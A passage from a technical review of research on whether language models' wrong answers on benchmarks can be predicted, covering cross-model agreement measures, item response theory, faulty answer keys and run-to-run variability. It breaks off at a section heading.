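Bradley also measured how many standard deviations each pair's agreement was above random choice. The median was 13.15, but this score grows with the number of questions both models got wrong as well as with the strength of their agreement. For the median pair, that number was about 4,600. With ten options per question, a score of 13 on that many questions means that the models chose the same wrong answer on only about 17% of them, compared with 11% by chance. This is far below Kim and colleagues' average of 42%. The studies used different models and different records of their answers, which may explain the gap.

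A study of more recent models found the highest agreement. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This figure can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. It may be the share of pairs that match or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. The second measure is usually higher. If four out of five failing models choose the same option, that option's share is 80%, but only six of the ten pairs match. The chance level is higher too. When two models fail and choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular option has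 an average share of 67%. If only one model fails, the share is 100%, and Manrique and colleagues don't specify whether they count such questions.

Majority voting provides firmer evidence that the models' errors coincide. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so if their errors were independent, a majority vote among all 15 would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini alone at 90.5%. Wrong answers rarely outvote the right one if they are scattered over several options, so many of the models must have given the same wrong answers to the same questions.

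The models tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they chose a specific, plausible option instead. All 15 models missed a question about the composition of Congress whose answer was "none". Someone who had noticed this pattern could predict that a model would not choose "none of the above" without knowing any Colombian law.

### Separating shared errors from tempting options

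Two other studies from 2026 replace the baseline of 1/(k − 1) with one that allows for uneven choices. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 four-option questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Each model answered every question several times, and Ding used its most frequent answer.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Expected rate |
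|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The expected rate accounts for how often each model's wrong answers fall on each letter. This is sensible because, in a separate check, GPT-4.1 chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding had shuffled the options. Agreement exceeded the expected rate by a statistically significant margin for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Preferences for certain letters therefore can't explain the agreement, but the content of the answers still could, since the baseline doesn't account for one answer being more tempting than the others on a particular question.

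These counts also give a rough value of w for current models. GPT-4.1's modal answer was right on 48% of all GPQA questions. If it missed about 24 of these 46, Haiku's and Sonnet's answers would each have matched about 42% of its wrong answers, and Opus's would have matched 25%. There are too few questions to reliably distinguish the three, but the values are close to those implied by the leaderboards.

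Tieman and Markou base their baseline on other models' wrong answers to the same question, so it allows for some wrong answers being more tempting than others because of their content. The corrected agreement still averaged about 0.14 across their 38 models, including GPT-5.6, which means that models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected.

However, this excess could come entirely from models failing on the same questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, share 60% of their errors, and give the same answer on half of those shared errors, the same rate as for other pairs of models. They then give the same wrong answer on 9% of all questions, and at least one is wrong on 42%, so the observed agreement is 0.21. The baseline, which assumes independent errors, is 0.09. The corrected score is 0.14, even though the two models' choices of wrong answer are no more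 alike than any other pair's. Tieman and Markou note that their measure combines the two effects and leave separating them to later work.

They also found a way to guess which models make similar errors without giving them a test. They collected replies to open-ended requests, such as one for a pun, and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' replies together instead of separately. After a correction for how often each character appeared, pairs with the most shared structure had an average corrected agreement of 0.167 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for pairs with the least. This measure could help someone choose a stand-in for a model that is expensive to run, although the relationship is too weak to be reliable for any single pair.

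### Answers without options

When a model writes its own answer, two wrong answers are very unlikely to match by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two random wrong answers would match about once in 1,000 times. A high rate of agreement would be impressive, but models can often get such questions wrong without their wrong answers being predictable. Ding found that even when models were confidently wrong on AIME, they often didn't keep giving the same wrong number.

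Different models fail on some of the same free-form questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17. On GPQA with the answer options removed, every model tested missed the same 12.7% of questions. These figures only measure whether the models were wrong, so their wrong answers might all have been different.

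In some cases the content matches as well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of free-form science questions, examines six questions on which four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The study traces the agreement on the other four to a shared convention or assumption. On a chemistry problem, for instance, all four models gave the energy released per mole, while the expected answer was per gram. Another model, or a chemist with the same habit, could have predicted that answer by solving the problem. Because the study selected these cases for their unanimity, they don't show how common such matches are.

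For numerical estimates, comparing the size and direction of errors is more useful than checking for exact matches. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. On the main set of questions, errors had a correlation of 0.59 between two different small models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Squaring these correlations shows that another model's errors account for about 35% of the variation in the target's errors, while those in a second answer from the target account for about 83%. Another model's error is therefore a useful but limited guide to whether the target will guess too high or too low. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

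Kim and colleagues found something similar when 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. For typical pairs of models from different developers, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher when both models were more accurate. But every model's error is measured against the same human rating, so if the person scored an applicant unusually low, all the models seem to have rated that applicant too high. As models become more accurate, their own errors shrink and this shared part makes up more of the measured error, so the correlation could rise even if the models were not becoming more alike.

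### Testing forecasts directly

All of these studies treat one model's answers as forecasts of another's, so agreement between models is a proxy for predictability. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to ask a predictor which wrong answer a language model will give on questions with more than two options, and to score the predictor only on the questions the model gets wrong.

The closest experiments each lack one part of such a test. Hase and Potts had their simulator name the option the target would choose, and instructed it not to assume the target would be right. But their questions had only two options, so predicting that the target would be wrong also determined which wrong answer it would give. In one version of the method in *Generalized Correctness Models*, the predictor receives only the question and the target's name, as a true forecaster would, but it predicts only whether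 the answer will be right.

There is some reason to trust the proxy when the predictor is a language model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues, who argue that models are better at predicting the outputs of similar models. If this also holds for errors, pairs with high agreement should be good at predicting each other's wrong answers. People may be drawn to different wrong answers, which would make them worse predictors than another model. But someone with long experience of a particular model may know habits that no other model shares.

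A direct test would also have to avoid penalising good judgement. Suppose a predictor estimates that the target has a probability q of answering a question wrongly and, if it does, a probability r of choosing a particular wrong option. Forecasting that option succeeds with probability q·r, while forecasting the correct answer succeeds with probability 1 − q, so the wrong option is the better forecast only if q is greater than 1/(1 + r). With r = 0.6, the target must be more than 62.5% likely to err. For a model with 90% accuracy, few questions may reach that level. As with the double-negative rule, a predictor that maximises its raw score would then mostly copy the answer key, and its w would be close to zero however much it knew about the target's mistakes.

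Researchers could avoid this by asking the predictor to forecast, for every question, both the probability that the target model will be wrong and the wrong answer it would give. AUROC or the Brier skill score would measure the first forecast, and the share of the target's errors named correctly would measure the second. The baseline for the second should be the most common wrong answer among other models, since a predictor can learn that without studying the target. If 70% of other models' errors on each question fall on one option, and the target's errors follow the same pattern, guessing that option every time would correctly name 70% of the target's errors. Only a higher share would show that the predictor knows something specific to the target.

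## Hard questions and faulty answer keys as rival explanations

The agreement studies suggest that accurate models' wrong answers are easier to predict than those of weaker models. Hard questions and faulty answer keys can each make errors look more predictable as accuracy rises, even if the models don't share more habits. Some questions are hard for every model, and accurate models err mostly on the hardest ones. Some of their recorded errors are also right answers that a faulty key marks wrong.

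### Models that fail on the same hard questions

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, which each of two models has a 95% chance of getting right, and 500 hard ones, where the chance is 25%. Each model is right 60% of the time. Within each group of questions, the two models' results are independent. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of the easy questions and 62.5% of the hard ones, or 76.5% overall. Error consistency treats all questions as equally hard, so it compares this 76.5% with the 52% expected from two independent models with 60% accuracy, which results in a score of 0.51. The CAPA score is 0.28 if there are four options and the models choose among the wrong ones at random.

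Questions that are hard for both models can make their similarity appear to rise or fall with accuracy. If both models improve to 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones, their accuracy is 0.9 and their error consistency drops to 0.11. On another test, two weak models might each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, so their error consistency is zero. Two stronger models might always get the same 800 of the 1,000 questions right and have a 50% chance on each of the other 200. Their accuracy is also 0.9, but their error consistency is 0.44.

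In all these examples, when both models are wrong, they pick the same option one third of the time, because difficulty affects whether a model errs but not which wrong option it picks.

### Item response theory

Any correction for chance needs a null model, a set of assumptions about how often independent models would agree. The null models behind error consistency and CAPA include the models' accuracies but nothing about individual questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty and reanalysed records from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Garg was an author of both studies.

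They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse tests taken by people. Its simplest version here gives each model an ability, θ, and each item two numbers, a and d:

probability that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢ·θⱼ + dᵢ)

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. The number d is called the item's difficulty, although a larger d makes the item easier. The number a, the item's discrimination, sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. If a = 1 and d = 0, a model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of success and one with ability 1 has an 84% chance. Raising d to 1 increases these chances to 84% and 98%.

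Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so HELM's 14,042 questions became 56,168 items. A model gets a wrong option "right" by not choosing it. The fitted d for a wrong option reflects how often models choose it, so this null model accounts for commonly chosen wrong options as well as hard questions.

After fitting the null model, the researchers subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, which was 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They then measured how strongly these residuals were correlated between each pair of language models. A positive correlation means that the two models succeed and fail together more often than the null model predicts.

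When the researchers assumed that every item had the same difficulty, the correlations were strongly positive, much as the earlier studies would suggest. Giving each item its own difficulty made the correlations far smaller on both leaderboards, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when the researchers treated each question as one item.

Part of this drop is built into the method. The fitted difficulty of an item roughly reproduces the number of models that got it right, so the models' residuals on that item sum to nearly zero. The average correlation between pairs must then be close to −1/(m − 1) for m models, or −0.014 for the 72 on HELM, even if all the models are alike. The refit can therefore show that some pairs are more similar than others, but a low average isn't evidence that the models are independent.

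### How the choice of models changes the result

As an extreme case, suppose ten identical copies of a model all miss the same 100 questions out of 1,000. A null model fitted only to the copies treats those 100 questions as impossible and the other 900 as trivial, so it predicts every result perfectly and leaves no excess agreement. If the fit also includes ten unrelated models that usually get the 100 questions right, the null model can no longer treat those questions as impossible, and the copies' shared failures count as excess agreement.

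In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They began with only the OpenAI models on HELM and found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other developers, the estimated correlations among the same OpenAI models rose.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 57 simpler models they had trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and logistic regressions. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the forests appeared uncorrelated despite their common design. The correlation emerged after they added the other types and 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same on every item.

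This leaves two explanations for the low correlations on HELM. The models may be independent once difficulty is accounted for, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes are counted as difficulty. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which is correct. The evidence is clearer on HuggingFace, which has more varied models. When they gave each model two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These matched developers and model families more closely than subjects such as mathematics or reading, so they conclude that some of the similarity on HuggingFace is genuine.

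### A null model that explains everything

The same paper proves that some null model can explain away any amount of agreement. The proof sorts questions into types by which models get them right. With two models there are four types: both right, both wrong, only the first right and only the second right. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so one model's result adds no information about the other's, and the two are independent. For m models, 2^m types are always enough.

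A related theorem shows that if increasingly flexible null models fit the data ever more closely, the remaining correlation between any two language models shrinks to zero. Jo and colleagues observed this on both leaderboards when they increased the number of abilities per language model from one to 64.

A null model with a question type for "questions that these two models both miss" is useless, because it only restates the agreement it is supposed to explain. The researchers therefore recommend choosing null models on theoretical grounds instead of by how well they fit. Evaluators should compare several reasonable null models and investigate any differences in the results. They should also justify the models and questions they select.

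When the goal is to predict errors, the choice of null model depends on what information the predictor is meant to have. Question difficulty and tempting wrong options help predict errors, so agreement that they explain is still predictable. Only agreement beyond what a null model with both factors predicts can show that two models share something more specific.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives an example of a clue that comes from the question. All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion, so someone with a rough idea of the true size could predict the direction of a model's error without seeing any of its answers. But this tendency accounts for only part of the similarity between models' errors. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.83, and it was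 still 0.69 after the researchers removed the trend with size.

### Does difficulty explain the trend with accuracy?

Goel and colleagues considered whether difficulty could explain why CAPA rises with capability. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly and calculated the average CAPA for each group. The average was nearly constant, rising slightly on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder.

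This seems to conflict with Jo and colleagues' result, but the analyses control for different things:

| Analysis | Allows for question difficulty | Allows for tempting options | Shows the trend with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both models are wrong | No | No | Yes |
| CAPA on all questions | No | No | Yes |
| CAPA in groups of similar difficulty | Mostly | No | No |
| Item response model | Yes | Yes | No |

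Measuring CAPA within groups of similarly difficult questions should remove most of the effect of shared difficulty, if chance agreement is calculated from the models' accuracies in each group. Goel and colleagues don't specify whether they calculate it this way. If they do, the remaining similarity must have another source, and tempting wrong options are an obvious candidate. The item response model accounts for tempting options as well as difficulty, which could explain why Jo and colleagues find so little remaining similarity.

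Neither analysis shows whether similarity still rises with accuracy after accounting for difficulty. Goel and colleagues' check averages over models of all capabilities, and Jo and colleagues don't report how the remaining correlation varies with accuracy. Kim and colleagues' regression does show similarity rising with accuracy, but it controls only for model features such as developer and size. Difficulty alone cannot explain that trend, because it doesn't affect which wrong option a model picks. But accurate models may err on questions whose wrong options are more tempting, which could explain it.

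### Accurate models err on different questions

Two models of different accuracy get different questions wrong, so the hit rate on errors, w, is measured on different questions for each model. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 four-option questions contain a tempting wrong option. On these questions, a predictor correctly names the wrong option chosen in 80% of each model's errors. On the rest, it guesses among the three wrong options and is right for a third of the errors.

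| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on questions with a tempting option | 100 | 80 |
| Number the predictor named | 80 | 64 |
| Errors on other questions | 300 | 20 |
| Number the predictor named | 100 | 7 |
| w | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The strong model looks much more predictable only because it has stopped making most of the errors whose wrong answers were hard to predict. For each kind of question, the predictor does equally well on both models. Selection can also lower the strong model's w, if its remaining errors are mostly on long calculations with no popular wrong answer.

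One remedy is to compare the models only on questions that both get wrong. If the weak model also misses all 100 questions that the strong model misses, w is 0.71 for both models on that set, and the apparent difference disappears. But this discards 300 of the weak model's 400 errors, and on small tests very few may remain. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions, each pair had only 12 to 15 shared errors. If 10 of 15 answers match, the 95% interval for the match rate is about 0.42 to 0.85.

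Matching on difficulty wastes less data because it uses all the errors of both models, including those on questions that only one of them missed. Researchers can group questions by how many other models get them right, calculate the weak model's w in each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the strong model's errors. If the groups separate the two kinds of question in the example, the weak model's adjusted w is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.71, the same as the strong model's.

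Matching has its own weaknesses. Difficulty depends on which models the researchers use to measure it, as Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows. Two equally hard questions can also differ in how tempting their wrong options are. For example, 70% of models might miss each question, with all the errors falling on one wrong option in the first and spread evenly over three in the second. Matching on the share of errors that fall on the most popular wrong option would deal with this.

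Matching cannot compensate for having too few errors, whatever the method. To reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two values of w near 0.6, a study needs about 380 errors from each model. A model with 90% accuracy makes that many on 3,800 questions, while one with 98% accuracy needs 19,000 questions. Many familiar benchmarks are now too small. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which covers a 198-question subset of GPQA, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, or nine errors. Vals AI no longer tests new models on this set because scores are so high.

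### Right answers that count as errors

When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer receives an error. This matters most for accurate models, because they make few real errors and give the right answer to most of the faulty questions. Let f be the share of questions with a wrong key and t the model's true accuracy. Then, approximately,

share of recorded errors that are really right answers = f·t / (f·t + 1 − t)

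The formula leaves out the rare cases in which a wrong answer happens to match the wrong key.

| Wrong keys | True accuracy 60% | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 2% | 3% | 15% | 49% |
| 6.5% | 9% | 37% | 76% |

If the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, about half of the recorded errors of a model with 98% true accuracy are actually right answers. For a model with 60% true accuracy, the share is 3%.

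The table also gives w, the hit rate on errors, for a predictor that always forecasts the true answer. This predictor uses no information about the target, but when 2% of keys are wrong, its w is 0.49 for the most accurate model and 0.03 for the least accurate. The hit rate on errors was supposed to give no credit for forecasting the right answers, but it does when keys are faulty.

Faulty answer keys also create agreement between models. When two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they appear to agree on a wrong answer. The next table shows how often two models give the same answer when both are marked wrong, with four options per question and 2% of keys wrong. The table assumes that real errors fall at random among the wrong options, so without faulty keys every figure would be 0.33. In the last column, 60% of each model's real errors are on questions the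 other model also gets wrong.

| True accuracy of both models | Real errors independent | 60% of real errors on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Apparent agreement rises steeply with accuracy, even though the models have no tendency to choose the same wrong options. The effect is smaller when the models share more real errors, because the faulty questions then make up a smaller share of the questions both models miss.

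### How many keys are wrong

The best-known estimate of question errors concerns MMLU, the multiple-choice test behind the HELM records. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had people re-examine 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained errors. Among the virology questions they analysed, the figure was 57%.

If all of these errors were wrong keys, the calculation behind the last column would give agreement of 0.37 for two models with 60% true accuracy and 0.61 for two with 90%. That 24-point rise is about as large as the 22-point rise that Kim and colleagues' regression predicts between less and more accurate pairs on HELM. Faulty keys probably explain less of the HELM trend than this comparison suggests, because some flawed questions are ambiguous or have several right answers, and typical HELM models may differ in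 accuracy by less than 30 points. They could still account for a substantial part of it.

The rate also varies between samples. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 questions from its MMLU sample with Gema and colleagues' expert labels and found that the experts had marked only nine (2.4%) as flawed. This sample may contain fewer questions from the worst subjects.

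For other benchmarks, most of the evidence comes from questions on which every model's answer differs from the key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to the 1,500 image questions in MMStar. On 134 of them (8.9%), all usable answers matched each other but not the key. When two models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions.

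Unanimity can also come from a shared misconception, so these counts are not error rates. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Even so, a few faulty keys would matter for the highest-scoring models. If 2% of GPQA Diamond's 198 keys are wrong, those four questions could account for nearly half of the best model's nine errors.

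Some questions have no valid answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and another has a garbled correct option. On a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No independent clinician judged these questions, so the study describes them only as needing review.

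### Finding faulty keys without deleting real errors

Researchers studying shared errors partly assume their answer if they clean a benchmark in the obvious way, by removing the questions on which capable models agree with one another and contradict the answer key. This also removes questions on which the models really do make the same mistake.

Results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, suggest how often this might happen. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) flagged a label when two strong image classifiers both confidently disagreed with it. Trained annotators then checked a sample of 1,000 flagged images. About two thirds of the labels flagged by this method but not by an older one were wrong. The annotators did not confirm an error in the remaining third, so removing every flagged image would also have removed some of the classifiers'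 real mistakes. The flags were more reliable when the classifiers were more confident.

Hao and colleagues also applied the method to MMLU, but used GPT-4o's answers as the standard there instead of human judgement. This is weak evidence for this purpose because GPT-4o may share the misconceptions of the models used for flagging.

Another approach is to find questions where the results don't fit the rest of the test. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses item response theory, which assumes that models' results on different questions are independent once ability is known. Under some further mild assumptions, models that answer any given question correctly should tend to have higher total scores. If better models do worse on a question, the method flags it, and a language model then reviews it. Flagging questions this way doesn't rely directly on agreement about a particular answer. But a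 question that misleads only strong models produces the same pattern as one with a wrong answer key, so a person still has to decide which it is.

Jo and colleagues' null model has the same ambiguity. When the answer key is wrong, the correct answer is marked wrong, and strong models tend to choose it. The item response model can fit this pattern and remove the resulting agreement, but it would do the same for a question where strong models tend to choose an option that really is wrong.

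### Agreement on cleaned data

Of these studies, only the one on Fermi problems repeats its analysis of shared errors after removing suspect questions. The researchers flagged 29 of the 529 questions (5.5%) because the models' estimates were close to one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the error that models shared on a question by only 5%, so faulty keys were not the main source of shared error.

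This is good evidence about those models but weak evidence about stronger ones. The 15 models gave an estimate of the right order of magnitude only 12% to 34% of the time. At such low accuracy, very few of the recorded errors are right answers marked wrong, so removing faulty keys could not have changed much. The same cleaning could have a far larger effect on models that are right 95% of the time.

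Ding's data lie between these extremes. All four models missed six of the 46 science questions, including one where the key is B and every model answered D. If the models were right on three of those six, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would share seven wrong answers out of 12 instead of 10 out of 15. Their agreement would fall from 67% to 58%, still well above the 31% that Ding expected by chance. The correction is small because GPT-4.1 was right on only about half of the questions.

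No published study appears to have repeated Kim and colleagues' or Goel and colleagues' analysis with corrected keys. Researchers could do this for HELM by using only the records for the 5,700 questions that Gema and colleagues re-examined. If agreement between models rises with accuracy mainly because of faulty keys, the rise would largely disappear on the questions that the experts found sound.

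Checking a very accurate model's recorded errors by hand takes little work, since a model with 98% true accuracy has only about 40 of them on 1,000 questions when 2% of the keys are wrong. This check misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because the benchmark counts that answer as right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found evidence of this pattern in two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On mislabelled test images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Language models could behave similarly if their training data included a benchmark's answers. Faulty keys would then hide some shared errors and also make some correct answers look like shared errors, so a thorough check should also include a sample of the answers recorded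 as right.

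## Whether a model repeats its own errors

Agreement between different models is only indirect evidence of how predictable one model's errors are. Asking the same model the same question many times gives a firmer limit on that predictability. If the model's answer changes from run to run, no predictor can be right every time.

### The ceiling set by the modal answer

Over many runs of the same question, the best constant forecast is the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. If a model answers B on 70% of runs, C on 20% and A on 10%, always forecasting B would match on 70% of runs, while varying the forecasts in the same proportions would match on only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. The modal answer's share of runs, averaged over a test, is therefore a ceiling on the raw prediction score. Only a predictor with information about the particular run, such as the first lines of the model's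 reasoning, could beat it.

Ding's samples show how much the ceiling can vary. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and ran each of their assigned questions 50 times.

| Model | Test | Average share of the modal answer | How often the modal answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 0.76 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 0.82 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.89 | 48% |
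| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 0.39 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 0.46 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 | 17% |

GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA's science questions, but it was more repeatable, with a ceiling seven points higher. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 of these questions with a single prompt and fixed versions of both models. The ceilings were again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1 mini, and each model's modal answer was right on 48% of questions. On the AIME mathematics questions, nobody could have predicted more than about half of any of these models' answers.

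In general, the ceiling still depends on accuracy. The modal answer is at least as common as the right answer, so the ceiling can't be lower than the model's accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, the ceiling is between 0.90 and 1, whatever wrong answers the model gives.

### A ceiling for errors

To separate errors from accuracy, researchers can set the right answers aside and look for the most common wrong one:

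ceiling on errors = (runs with the most common wrong answer) / (runs with any wrong answer)

The ceiling is the highest hit rate on errors, w, that a predictor can reach when forecasting what the model will answer if it is wrong. If a model answers a question correctly on six runs out of ten, answers B on three and C on one, the ceiling is 3/4, because B accounts for three of the four errors. For a whole test, the ceiling is the number of times the model gave its most common wrong answer to each question, summed over all questions, divided by the total number of errors. A model with 90% accuracy could have a ceiling of 1 if its wrong answer to a given question is always the same, or 0.33 if it chooses at random among three wrong options.

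In small samples, the measured ceiling rises with accuracy because accurate models give few wrong answers to count. Suppose a model chooses at random among three wrong options, so the true ceiling is 33%. Its most common wrong answer will make up 48% of its errors on average if it errs on 12 of 30 runs, and 63% if it errs on only three. Researchers can avoid this inflation by finding the most common wrong answer in half of the runs and measuring its share of the errors in the other half. They can also count how often two wrong runs give the same answer. If this rate is m, the ceiling is between m and √m.

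### Splitting error into bias and variance

The best-known study of repeated runs measures something different. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the right one. Variance is how far individual runs stray from the typical answer. In the main version, error is the log-loss, which is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability. If y puts all its probability on the right answer, f is the model's distribution on one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of these distributions, rescaled to add up to 1, then

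bias² = D(y, f̄)

variance = average of D(f̄, f) over runs

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The headline score is the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error on every run, and a score of 1 means that all its error comes from variation between runs.

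Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, MMLU, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each three times, so the variance they measured includes the effect of changing the examples. On SWE-bench, they measured error as the share of a program's tests that the model's code failed.

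#### Longer reasoning

In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. On GPQA, the longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had clearly higher error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this result may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how models reason, but it matters less to someone predicting a model's answers, who can treat long reasoning as a sign that another run may end differently, whatever the cause.

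When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group while bias stayed the same. A system that combines the answers of many runs is therefore more predictable than one that uses a single run.

#### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The pattern was similar for Gemma 3, but for Llama 3 error-incoherence did not rise even on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of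 the remaining error.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that these results are mixed at best and lean against the idea that larger models are more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the relationship is complex but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent, which is a weaker claim that the evidence supports.

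Hägele and colleagues also report that models changed their answer at least once on a large share of GPQA questions. This is weak evidence of instability because 30 runs give many chances for a change. A model that gives its most common answer on 95% of runs would change its answer at least once on 79% of questions.

### Why error-incoherence rises with accuracy

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-analysed the raw data and found that error-incoherence can rise with accuracy even while a model's answers become more stable. In the main experiments with open models, each run produces a single letter. The calculation gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and the others about 10⁻¹², because the logarithm of zero is infinite. With such small numbers, the formulas simplify. If p is the share of runs that give the modal answer and g is the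 share that give the right answer, then, apart from a constant factor,

error ≈ 1 − g

bias² ≈ p − g

variance ≈ 1 − p

If the modal answer is right, p equals g, so bias is zero and all the error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues show the effect with invented answers to a three-option question. A model that is right on eight runs out of nine has an error-incoherence of 1.000, the highest possible. A model that gives the same wrong answer on eight runs and the right answer on the other scores 0.125, although it departs from its usual answer just as often. A model that gives each option three times scores 0.940, so by this measure it is more coherent than the model that is nearly always right.

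Over a whole test, the formula becomes

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − ceiling) / (1 − accuracy)

where the ceiling is the average share of the modal answer. Subtracting this from 1 gives (ceiling − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy), which is the normalised gain over the answer key for a predictor that always forecasts the modal answer. Error-incoherence therefore has the same bias as that gain and makes accurate models look harder to predict.

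In an invented example, two models answer 100 questions ten times each. On any question, a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The weaker model gives its most common answer to each question in eight of the ten runs, and that answer is right for 60 questions. The stronger model gives its most common answer in nine of the ten runs, and that answer is right for 95 questions.

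| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Answers that differ from the modal answer | 200 | 100 |
| Answers that are wrong | 440 | 140 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ceiling on errors | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The stronger model changes its answer half as often but has a much higher error-incoherence. The weaker model's error-incoherence is lower because it usually misses 40 of the questions, which add 320 wrong answers to the denominator but only 80 changes of answer to the numerator. If it learned to answer those 40 correctly as often as it now does the other 60, its error-incoherence would rise to 1.

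The same problem appears in a version that Hägele and colleagues calculated from squared error. That version needs no adjustment for tiny probabilities, so they aren't the cause. For single-letter answers, it equals the rate at which two runs disagree, divided by twice the error rate. This is 0.89 for the model that is right eight times in nine and 0.11 for the one that is wrong eight times in nine.

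#### How much of the original result survives

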